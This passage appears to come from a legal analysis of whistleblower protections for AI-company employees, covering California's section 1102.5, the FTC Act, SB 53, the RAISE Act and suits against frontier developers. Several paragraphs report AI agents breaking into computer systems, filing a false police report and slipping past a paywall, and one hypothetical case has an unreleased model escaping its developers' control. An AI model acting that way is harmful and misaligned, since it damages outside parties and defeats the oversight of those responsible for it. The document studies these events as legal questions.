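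In these cases, investigators could compare a company's claims with a detailed, published list of security requirements that the government had adopted. No equivalent standard exists for whether a model gives too much help toward a biological weapon, so an AI tester would depend on the wording of the particular contract. The security rules would not always help in case C, either, because the main Defense Department rule protects the government's information on a contractor's computers, and a company may keep its model weights on a separate system.

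Materiality would be harder to prove too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI could argue that a buyer who wanted fewer refusals would not have cared about a failed safety test. The employee could answer that wanting a model to carry out military orders is different from wanting it to help anyone build a biological weapon. But if she reported the test result and the agency kept paying, the company would have a much stronger argument that the result was not material.

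Agencies could avoid much of this dispute by writing safety requirements into their contracts, as they already do for other qualities. A December 2025 White House memorandum requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral, and directs agencies to treat those requirements as material to payment, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). After *Escobar*, labeling a requirement as material is helpful evidence but doesn't settle whether it is. The memorandum has no comparable requirement about dangerous capabilities.

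Section 3730(h) of the False Claims Act forbids a company to punish an employee for lawful efforts to stop a false claim, even if she never files a suit under the act. Those efforts can include a complaint to her manager. If the company retaliates, she has three years to sue, and can win her job back, double back pay, and compensation that covers her legal costs. The federal appeals court that covers California requires only that she have a reasonable, good-faith belief that her employer may be defrauding the government. The protection applies equally at private companies such as OpenAI and at public companies.

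But her report must concern fraud on the government. If she writes to her manager only that the model is unsafe, the company can say she was raising a technical problem, and section 3730(h) may not protect her. She should add that the company told an agency the model had passed, and that the agency is paying for it. In case E, she should identify the contract that promised the test the company skipped. In case A, she has nothing to report under this act unless the company had to tell the agency about the result. She also has nothing to report under it in case F, because the government has not paid for the model.

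## California's general whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a breach of almost any law, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of six kinds of misconduct and the False Claims Act protects reports of fraud on the government. The law that was breached does not need to include its own protection for whistleblowers. For example, a ban on teaching people to make explosives does not itself protect employees from being fired, but section 1102.5 can protect an employee who reports a breach of that ban. The section applies to private and public companies alike, so OpenAI's staff in California have the same protection under it as Google's.

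### Which reports it protects

Under the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She can report it to:

- any government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over her;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation.

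The statute protects reports to any government agency, so the employee in case B could take the contradictory test results to a public health agency that understands pathogens. The laws on government contractors often would not protect that report. The California statute does not cover reports to a newspaper, or reports that allege only a breach of foreign law, such as the European Union's AI rules.

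The protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Otherwise, a company might argue that the statute doesn't protect a safety tester who reports a failed test, because reporting it was part of her job.

The statute also covers reports of lawbreaking by someone other than the employer. In *Cardenas v. Fanaian* (2015), a California appeals court upheld a verdict for a dental worker who lost her job after telling the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. So in case C, an employee with evidence that a foreign agent was copying the model weights could report that crime, even though the company would be its victim. If she knew only that security was weak, she would need to find a law that required the company to improve it.

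Section 1102.5 separately protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. Refusing is riskier than reporting, because a California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the activity must actually be unlawful. An employee who reasonably but mistakenly believes an activity is illegal is therefore protected if she reports it, but not if she refuses to take part. A tester who is unsure of the law is safer putting her concern in writing before she declines to sign off on a release.

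A new employer also may not punish an employee for a report she made at an old job, and under section 98.6 of the Labor Code a company may not turn down an applicant for that reason. This could be valuable because there are so few frontier AI companies to work for, though a rejected applicant rarely learns why.

### Proving a claim

The California Supreme Court settled the test for these claims in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that the shop would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. He refused and complained to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, citing his performance. A federal judge ruled against him because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext, but the California Supreme Court held that he didn't have to. As under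 Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee needs to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

A year later, in a case against the nightclub Kolla's, the court decided that a report can be a disclosure even if the recipient already knows the facts. A bartender had complained to the owner that he owed her wages for three shifts, and he dismissed her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court had ruled that she disclosed nothing because the owner already knew whom he had paid. The Supreme Court's ruling helps employees of frontier AI companies a great deal, because their managers have often seen the same test results they are complaining about.

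The California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) created a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer punishes her within 90 days of her report. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence. It is in section 98.6 rather than 1102.5, but section 98.6 also protects reports made under 1102.5, so an employee has reason to plead both.

An employee who wins can get her job back, lost wages and legal fees. The same 2023 act lets her collect a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which is small compared with the equity many AI researchers hold. If she adds the judge-made claim for wrongful dismissal, she can also ask for punitive damages, which Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't allow. California has no award programme for these reports.

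An employee can go straight to court or complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within one year. California forbids employers to make staff waive their right to sue under the Labor Code. But according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, a court has barred the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that ban against arbitration agreements covered by federal law. If her contract requires arbitration, the company can therefore probably move her case to a private hearing.

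### Company policies and trade secrets

Employers may not adopt or enforce any rule or policy that prevents employees from making the reports the statute protects. This ban covers more recipients than the SEC's Rule 21F-17, since it includes every government agency and the company's managers. But it covers less information, because the employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a violation, while the SEC's rule also covers "possible" violations.

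AI companies could also use an exception for trade secrets. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply to policies that protect the confidentiality of trade secrets, or to action against employees who breach it. Suppose a tester sends a biology evaluation to a federal agency and the company dismisses her for disclosing a trade secret. She could argue that she didn't breach confidentiality, because federal law gives her immunity for reporting in confidence to an official. But the immunity doesn't expressly cover dismissal, so she would be relying on a court to read the two laws together. She would avoid the problem by first reporting to a manager who already has access to the evaluation.

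### Contractors and staff outside California

The statute protects employees, but many people who work on AI models are contractors. California makes it hard to classify workers that way, because the company must generally show that the worker is free from its control, has an independent business, and does work outside the company's usual business. A freelancer who spends months testing models under a developer's direction may well count as an employee, whatever her contract says, though the state exempts some professions from this test. The definition of "employer" also includes many companies that get workers through a staffing agency, so a data labeller supplied by an agency could have a claim against both the agency and the AI company.

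Staff at independent evaluation organisations have less protection than they may expect, because they are employed by the evaluator and not by the developer whose model they criticise. The developer can stop working with the evaluator without retaliating against any of its own employees.

California courts presume that the state's laws don't apply to events elsewhere. An engineer at OpenAI's New York office or at Google DeepMind in London probably can't use section 1102.5, even if managers in California decided to dismiss her. The New York engineer may be better protected in case A than her colleagues in San Francisco, because New York law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

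### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

On 9 June 2026, a former xAI engineer named Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, is the most detailed public attempt so far to apply section 1102.5 to AI safety. Kim has not yet proved its allegations.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, after working at Amazon and at Scale AI, which produces training data. That December xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba. He says he then began to complain that the company gave too little attention and money to safety. In January 2025 he warned Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that its chatbot Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and he raised similar concerns with Ba. In July he proposed to the head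 of a research team that xAI strengthen its biological evaluations and train Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety useless, said that "AI will kill us all anyway", and indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Kim also alleges that Ba misdescribed a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing required by European law, until Elon Musk intervened. If true, this may be the clearest legal violation in the complaint, but section 1102.5 covers only American law, and Kim doesn't claim to have reported the episode.

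His other concern was bias. In June 2025 he and Hendrycks began to study how Grok treated different racial groups, and Kim told Ba that the model was biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X, xAI's social network, and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Kim attributes this to clumsy instructions xAI had given the model to counter its supposed political bias. He moved to the safety team full time, and in August sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model. He later presented his findings to the head of legal and to Musk.

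On 12 September Kim gave Musk another update. He and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for the following week. On Monday the 15th, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Kim says Hendrycks told him that night that Ba had kept changing his reasons. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

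If a jury believed this, xAI would struggle to show that it would have dismissed him anyway. His July proposals and August report also fall within the 90 days before the dismissal, although his January warning doesn't. Hendrycks would be an important witness, but the companies would probably point out that he founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before the suit. They could argue that an outside adviser is not one of the recipients listed in section 1102.5, but Kim says he also took his concerns to Musk, Ba and the head of legal.

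Kim brings five claims: retaliation under section 1102.5, retaliation under section 98.6, wrongful dismissal, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract. He bases the last claim on his allegation that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He couldn't use section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, because xAI was a private company when it dismissed him.

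Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Their only known response to any of these events came before the suit, when xAI apologised for the Hitler posts in 2025 and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express. Ba left the company for the University of Toronto in February 2026. No ruling on Kim's allegations has emerged, so the legal questions they raise are still open.

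### Warning of a violation before it happens

According to Kim's lawyers, he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. That is a prediction, but section 1102.5 protects an employee whose information "discloses a violation", so a company can argue that it doesn't cover reports of violations that haven't happened yet. The part of the statute about refusing to take part in an activity gives this argument some support. It covers activity that "would result in" a violation, which suggests that the legislature knew how to refer to future breaches.

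An employee can reply that the statute exists to get violations reported and corrected, which works best when reports come early. On the company's reading, a tester who learned on Monday of an illegal release planned for Friday could be fired on Tuesday and have no claim. In the Parexel case, the Labor Department's review board held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report of a violation that hasn't yet occurred if the employee reasonably believes it is likely to happen. California courts don't have to follow the board, and the state's Supreme Court has not decided the question, but its approach in the Kolla's case suggests it would be reluctant to leave the tester unprotected.

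Even the board's rule requires a particular violation that is likely to happen. A planned release that would contradict the company's published safety claims meets that requirement. Kim's warning about weapons fits less well. xAI would break the federal explosives law he cites only if a user asked Grok for help with a weapon and got it, and xAI knew that this user intended a violent crime. Kim's complaint refers to users whose intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know", but the provision requires actual knowledge. A court could accept that Grok was dangerous and still find it unreasonable to believe that xAI was about to commit this crime.

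### Disagreements over policy

Courts also distinguish reporting a violation from disagreeing with a decision. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), which concerned a college administrator, a California appeals court held that section 1102.5 doesn't protect debatable differences of opinion about policy. Kim's complaint in December 2024 that safety had too few resources looks like such a difference, and xAI could say the same of his proposal for better evaluations. Most arguments about safety inside AI companies are disagreements of this kind, such as whether to test a model for another month before releasing it.

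An opinion can be protected if the facts behind it point to a breach of law. Christopher Ross, a deputy district attorney in Riverside County, told his superiors that he thought a murder defendant was innocent and recommended dropping the case. The county argued that he had only offered his view of the evidence, but in 2019 an appeals court let him sue. Prosecuting someone without probable cause violates the defendant's constitutional rights, and Ross didn't have to name the law in his reports. A tester who writes only that a model "isn't ready" is giving an opinion about when to release it. If she writes that it failed a test the company tells customers it passed, she has reported facts that show a violation, even if she cites no statute.

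### Can an employee always find some law?

The Institute for Law & AI calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. In *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) told California's working group on frontier models that a new law protecting AI employees who report lawbreaking would probably be redundant, because section 1102.5 already protects them. But both sources conclude that it does not protect an employee like the one in case A if the company has broken no law.

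The statute also protects reports of unsafe conditions that affect staff, as a separate subject from violations of law. The whistleblower notice at CSUDH, a state university in southern California, lists both, but mentions unsafe conditions only in relation to employee safety. A model that could help an outsider start an epidemic would not fall into this category, because it does not make the company's offices unsafe.

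On an optimistic view, the employee can nearly always name some law. American statutes are numerous and often vague, and she needs only a reasonable belief, even a mistaken one, that the company broke one of them. Kim's lawyers have taken this approach. Besides the explosives law, they cite California's bans on unfair business practices and on misrepresenting a product to consumers, and a section of the state's Government Code. The ban on unfair practices is the most useful, because a practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. On that reading, releasing a model that helps people make weapons could itself be the violation.

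The statute has limits. In *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007), a teacher reported that a football coach had recommended a weight-gain drink to a student, and a jury found that the school had dismissed the teacher for reporting it. The appeals court reversed the verdict because no law forbade the coach's advice. The advice could be called unfair or careless, but if courts accepted such labels in place of a violation, the statute would cover anything an employee thinks harmful.

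The Government Code passage that Kim cites has the same problem. It refers to the need for "proactive guardrails" against bioterrorism, cyberattacks and discrimination, which is close to what worries the employee in case A. But it is a declaration of principle in a 2024 act mainly about the state government's own use of AI, and it is hard to see how a company could violate it. The passage may help Kim more with his separate claim for wrongful dismissal, which depends on public policy. If the court accepts it there, employees in case A would gain a new argument.

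Employees in industries with detailed safety rules don't have this problem. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for a California manufacturer and lost his job after complaining that it shipped parts that had failed inspection. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let him sue for wrongful dismissal because federal aviation regulations covered the inspections. In his case against AECOM, Christian Nielsen could not tie bad fire-safety designs to shareholder fraud. Under a statute like California's, he might only have had to cite a building code. AI testers had no comparable rules to cite when the institute wrote its analysis.

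Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. These duties are part of a state statute, so an employee who reports a breach can rely on section 1102.5. SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or handling the most serious safety incidents. Section 1102.5 would also cover other employees, such as a web engineer who came across evidence of a breach.

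This considerably improves the employee's position in several of the six cases. In case B, the false claim that the model passed its tests is probably itself a violation. In case E, a company that skips a test promised in its framework has broken the law as well as its own policy. In case A, if the company left the biological result out of the summary it had to publish, the employee has a violation to report, and the institute's objection no longer defeats her claim.

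A company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Bullock and Arnold warned the working group of a similar effect, arguing that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. If a framework says the company "may" run a biological evaluation, the employee in case E has nothing to report. A company that publishes the alarming result in case A and still releases the model may have fully complied with SB 53.

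Case F depends on what the company has told the state. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If the company's summaries omit signs that it may be losing control of its model, the employee can report the omission. Section 1102.5 gives her little to rely on if the company has described those signs accurately and carried on with the work.

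## Consumer-protection and unfair-competition law

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who can point to a law her company has broken. Consumer-protection law is promising here because it bans misleading and unfair conduct in every industry, even if no safety rules exist for the product. The main federal provision is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC enforces it against both private and public companies. Consumers can't sue under it, but every state has a similar law.

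### Broken safety promises as deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which courts have largely followed. It asks three things:

- whether the company made a claim, omitted a fact or did something that was likely to mislead consumers;
- whether a consumer acting reasonably would have understood it that way;
- whether the point was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it.

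The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. An employee therefore needs less evidence than under Rule 10b-5, where a lot depends on whether the executive who made a public statement had already seen the relevant test result.

The misleading claim can appear outside an advertisement. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated privacy policies on company websites as promises and charged companies that broke them with deception. A published safety policy is a similar promise about what the company does before it releases a model. A system card, a developer's published report on a new model's tests and risks, contains factual claims about what the company did and found.

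The FTC has brought cases that resemble case B, where the company says its model passed its safety tests. In 2020 it accused Zoom, the video-call company, of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of claiming 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53%. Both companies settled. An employee in case B could likewise give the FTC both the published claim and the contrary result.

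Materiality is also easier to show here than in securities law. The FTC presumes that explicit claims, and claims about health or safety, are material. The company could try to rebut this presumption by arguing that people who use a model to draft emails don't care what it would tell a biologist. The employee could reply that many customers would not knowingly pay for a product that helps people make biological weapons, even if they would never ask it about such weapons themselves.

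The outcome in Case E, the skipped test, depends on how firmly the policy is worded, as it does under Rule 10b-5. If the company says that it tests every model, each new customer who reads this after testing stops reads a false statement. The FTC doesn't need to show that the company was insincere when it first published the policy. But a company may openly change its policy before it skips the test, and then the employee can complain only that the new policy is worse.

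Eight states made a similar argument in separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states' claim is harder to prove than the one in case B, which rests on a recorded test failure, because whether testing is adequate is a matter of judgment. BLB&G's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements on Meta's platforms, also treats broken promises to put safety first as deception.

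Companies can also dispute what a reasonable consumer would have understood. A customer sued Anthropic over how much use its paid plans included. Mealey's reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company told a federal judge its terms were clear and the customer's reading of them required "impermissible leaps". The company in case B could likewise point to its definition of "passed", but that defence is much weaker if the claim is on the front page of the system card and the definition is on page 90.

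### Releasing a dangerous model as an unfair practice

In case A the company has said nothing about the test result, so the employee may have no deception to report. The FTC can also act against unfair practices. Under the definition Congress enacted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

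In 1984, the FTC decided that International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by failing to adequately warn owners that hot fuel could shoot out of some of its tractors when the driver opened the tank. The company knew about the danger, and the fuel burned about a dozen people, one of them fatally. The FTC reasoned that farmers couldn't protect themselves against a danger they didn't know about. The public in case A knows even less than the farmers did, and people who never use the model can't avoid an epidemic by choosing a different model.

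The company would argue that a terrorist, not its model, would cause the injury. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected a comparable defence in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website where users could create and send cheques, but it did not properly verify that they owned the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on other people's money. The court held that Neovi had itself caused the harm by providing a service so open to fraud. The victims were not Neovi's customers, which also helps the employee because the victims in case A need not be customers either.

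The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, left a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network, and nobody could show that a criminal had used it. In its 2016 ruling against LabMD, the FTC said a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. A federal appeals court in Atlanta doubted that reading when it put the FTC's order on hold, and later threw the order out because it was too vague to enforce. Under the FTC's reading, a small chance of an epidemic is enough, but if the appeals court's doubts were right, an employee in case A needs evidence that someone is likely to misuse the model and succeed.

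Even then, the FTC would weigh the danger against the model's benefits, which are large and widely shared. The employee's best answer is that the FTC should compare releasing the model as it is to releasing it with a warning or better safeguards, which would preserve most of the benefits.

The FTC has recently become more cautious about such cases. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC's theory was that Rytr had given users the means to deceive people. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the case. In December 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman, the FTC cancelled the settlement order, reasoning that the possibility of misuse alone doesn't make a tool unlawful. An epidemic is far worse than a fake review, but a company would cite the Rytr decision against any employee who said she reasonably believed that the release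 in case A was unfair.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said the investigation concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)).

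On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). They asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies said about safety with what happened, as it would in case B. The investigation also covers METR, the independent research group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents.

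In the latest known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic filed for its public offering the same day and told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced no action against either company, and Infobae noted that an investigation is not an accusation of lawbreaking.

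Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that logs showed the systems had been following instructions. If he is right about the logs, the company in case D can't easily claim that its agent carried out the intrusion on its own. Ferguson also co-chairs a White House task force that has told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. An employee who knew of an unreported incident could tell the task force, but it is unclear whether a company breaks any law by not reporting one.

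Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and a clearer violation to report than an unfair practice. If a manager told staff to delete test logs after the October demands arrived, an employee could report it without arguing that the company had acted unfairly.

The FTC's sanctions are often mild at first. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has had to use a slower procedure to recover consumers' money. Most cases end in a 20-year order, and the company pays penalties only if it breaks the order. The order can matter more to employees than the money. If an order required an AI company to test its models before release, for example, skipping the test in case E would breach federal law.

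### Who protects an employee who goes to the FTC

The FTC Act has no anti-retaliation protection and no award programme. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jan Schakowsky introduced a bill in 2021 that would have added both, but Congress did not pass it. An employee whose company fires her for writing to the FTC must therefore look to other laws for protection.

In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code generally protects employees who report violations of section 5 of the FTC Act to the FTC, because section 5 is a federal statute and the FTC is a government agency. An employee of a public company may also have a claim under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley if she reasonably believes that the deception was also wire fraud. Outside California, protection otherwise depends on state law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that general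 anti-retaliation laws in various states may protect employees who report deceptive practices or other violations of state law, and that some allow punitive damages. It calls these laws a patchwork that is often a poor fit for the AI industry.

One federal consumer law, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, does protect whistleblowers. It bars manufacturers, distributors and retailers from punishing employees who report violations of product-safety law to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. An employee who is punished has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the act covered AI models, it would largely solve case A. Manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours, when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public, so the company's silence about the test result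 could then be a violation.

The act probably doesn't cover chatbots, because it defines a consumer product as an "article" made or distributed for people to use in homes, schools and similar settings, and "article" suggests a physical object. A lawyer could argue that software sold to households also counts, since some courts have treated chatbots as products in injury suits, but those courts were applying state liability law.

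The definition includes component parts, so the act may cover a model built into something physical. In November 2025 a consumer group reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches. An employee of the toymaker who reported such a defect would have a good claim. An OpenAI employee would have to show that OpenAI was a manufacturer of the bear, and she still could not use the act for a danger unrelated to toys.

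### New York's appeal to AI employees

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report "dangerous" or possibly unlawful conduct in AI development, according to *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026). Her office opened a confidential online portal for the reports. A summary on Mondaq lists the laws she said she could use.

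The first is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An employee in case D who knew that her company had concealed a serious intrusion might have a breach of the Act to report, even if nobody had committed a crime in the intrusion itself.

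James also cited the SHIELD Act, which requires companies to protect New Yorkers' personal data with reasonable security. Model weights are not personal data, so the act helps little in case C unless the same weak controls also expose customer records. For hacking, she cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer intrusion. She also has general authority to act against illegal business conduct, and since February 2026 she has been able to sue under New York's consumer law over unfair practices as well as deceptive ones.

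Engineers who work in New York are well placed to report danger through the portal, because the state's employment law can protect such a report even if the company broke no law. An engineer there must usually try to warn her employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably fears that managers would destroy evidence. An engineer in San Francisco can use the same portal, but she would depend on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code for protection, and that section doesn't specify whether a breach of another state's statute counts.

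In November James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) advises companies to make sure their public claims about AI match documented practices. Insiders are well placed to notice discrepancies between the two.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of its Business and Professions Code, bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Each of the three words is a separate ground for a suit.

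Under the "unlawful" ground, a company that breaks almost any law in the course of business has also engaged in unfair competition, so a plaintiff can sometimes sue over a law that she could not enforce directly. In 1998 the California Supreme Court allowed a private group to sue shops for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute banning those sales gave the group no right to sue. This ground matters a great deal to outsiders but much less to employees, who can already report the underlying breach under section 1102.5.

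A claim on the "unfair" ground doesn't require showing that the company broke another law, so it is useful to Devin Kim in his suit against xAI. But California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm of the practice against its usefulness, some use the FTC's test, and others ask whether the practice goes against a policy that the legislature has already written into law. SB 53 might supply such a policy for an employee in case A, because it addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models.

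Private plaintiffs can win an order stopping the practice and the return of money that the company took from them, but not damages. Since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

Four nonprofits used this law on 12 November 2026 to ask a court to stop the development of more advanced AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court.

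Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes the July attack by OpenAI's agents and says that agents also tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. It also cites Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent harm.

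The complaint accuses the companies of business practices that create a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that injures health or interferes with the free use of property, and a public nuisance affects a whole community. Because computers are property, the plaintiffs can describe a break-in by an AI agent as interference with their use. The plaintiffs could also base the "unlawful" ground on computer-crime and weapons statutes, but these generally require proof of what the defendant knew or intended.

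The plaintiffs want an order that stops the companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* also reports their claim that the threat has made them divert resources from other planned work. That allegation addresses the requirement of lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy that threatened its mission.

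An order would not switch off existing chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No ruling has emerged.

The nuisance theory has some support in California. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. Selling the paint was legal at the time. Frontier AI companies' own warnings could serve as equivalent evidence that they knew of the dangers.

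Most of the harm the plaintiffs fear lies in the future, which weakens their case. In 1994 a California appeals court rejected a nuisance claim by property owners near fuel tanks at an Orange County airport, because their fear of a fire was not a present interference with their property. The plaintiffs can answer that the intrusions have already happened. But all the incidents in the complaint's opening paragraphs involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX is weaker. The companies can also ask the judge to decline to rule, since California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to regulate a complex industry that lawmakers could regulate themselves.

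State attorneys general are testing the same arguments in court. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the eight states suing OpenAI also allege a public nuisance and want the court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending when the nonprofits sued.

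### What a ruling would do to an employee's reasonable belief

An employee in case A who calls the release a public nuisance is relying on an untested theory. She can point out that attorneys general from both parties have adopted it, but a complaint shows only what a plaintiff's lawyer is prepared to argue, and a California court could still ask her what law forbade the release. Some of the states' own lawyers doubt how far existing law reaches. Attorneys general from 23 states told Congress that they were using state law against frontier developers but that federal oversight was "urgently needed", according to Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*.

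An employee's position would improve well before any final victory for the nonprofits. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the alleged conduct, even if it happened, breaks no law. If the judge refuses, an employee can say that a court has found the theory plausible. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other California courts, but the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct is illegal.

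A final order against the companies would help her further. Releasing a dangerous model could then be an unlawful business practice, and deliberately disobeying the order would be a crime that any employee could report. The order might even cover case F, in which an unreleased model may be escaping its developers' control, because the nonprofits object to development itself. They don't need to show that the company released the model or lied about it.

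If the companies win, the effect on employees depends on the judge's reasons. A ruling that the nonprofits had no right to sue, or that the legislature should decide, would leave open whether the conduct was lawful. A decision that building or releasing a dangerous model is not a nuisance until it hurts someone would harm employees who later relied on the same theory, especially if an appeals court made it, because they would be contradicting settled law. It should not defeat the claim of an employee who had already reported, since courts judge whether her belief was reasonable by what she could have known then.

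Either way, an employee with a particular test result has a better argument than the nonprofits, who have to persuade a judge that five companies' entire development programmes are unlawful. The employee in case A can report that one company knew one of its models had given substantial help toward a biological weapon. A defeat for the nonprofits would not affect reports based on deception, as in case B, or on a breach of SB 53.

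## Export controls and sanctions

Consumer law does little to help the employee in case C, whose company guards its model weights so poorly that a foreign state could steal them. Export-control law looks like a better fit, because Congress wrote it to keep sensitive technology away from foreign powers. Its rules on AI have changed several times since January 2025, so whether she has a violation to report can depend on the date.

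### Licences and deemed exports

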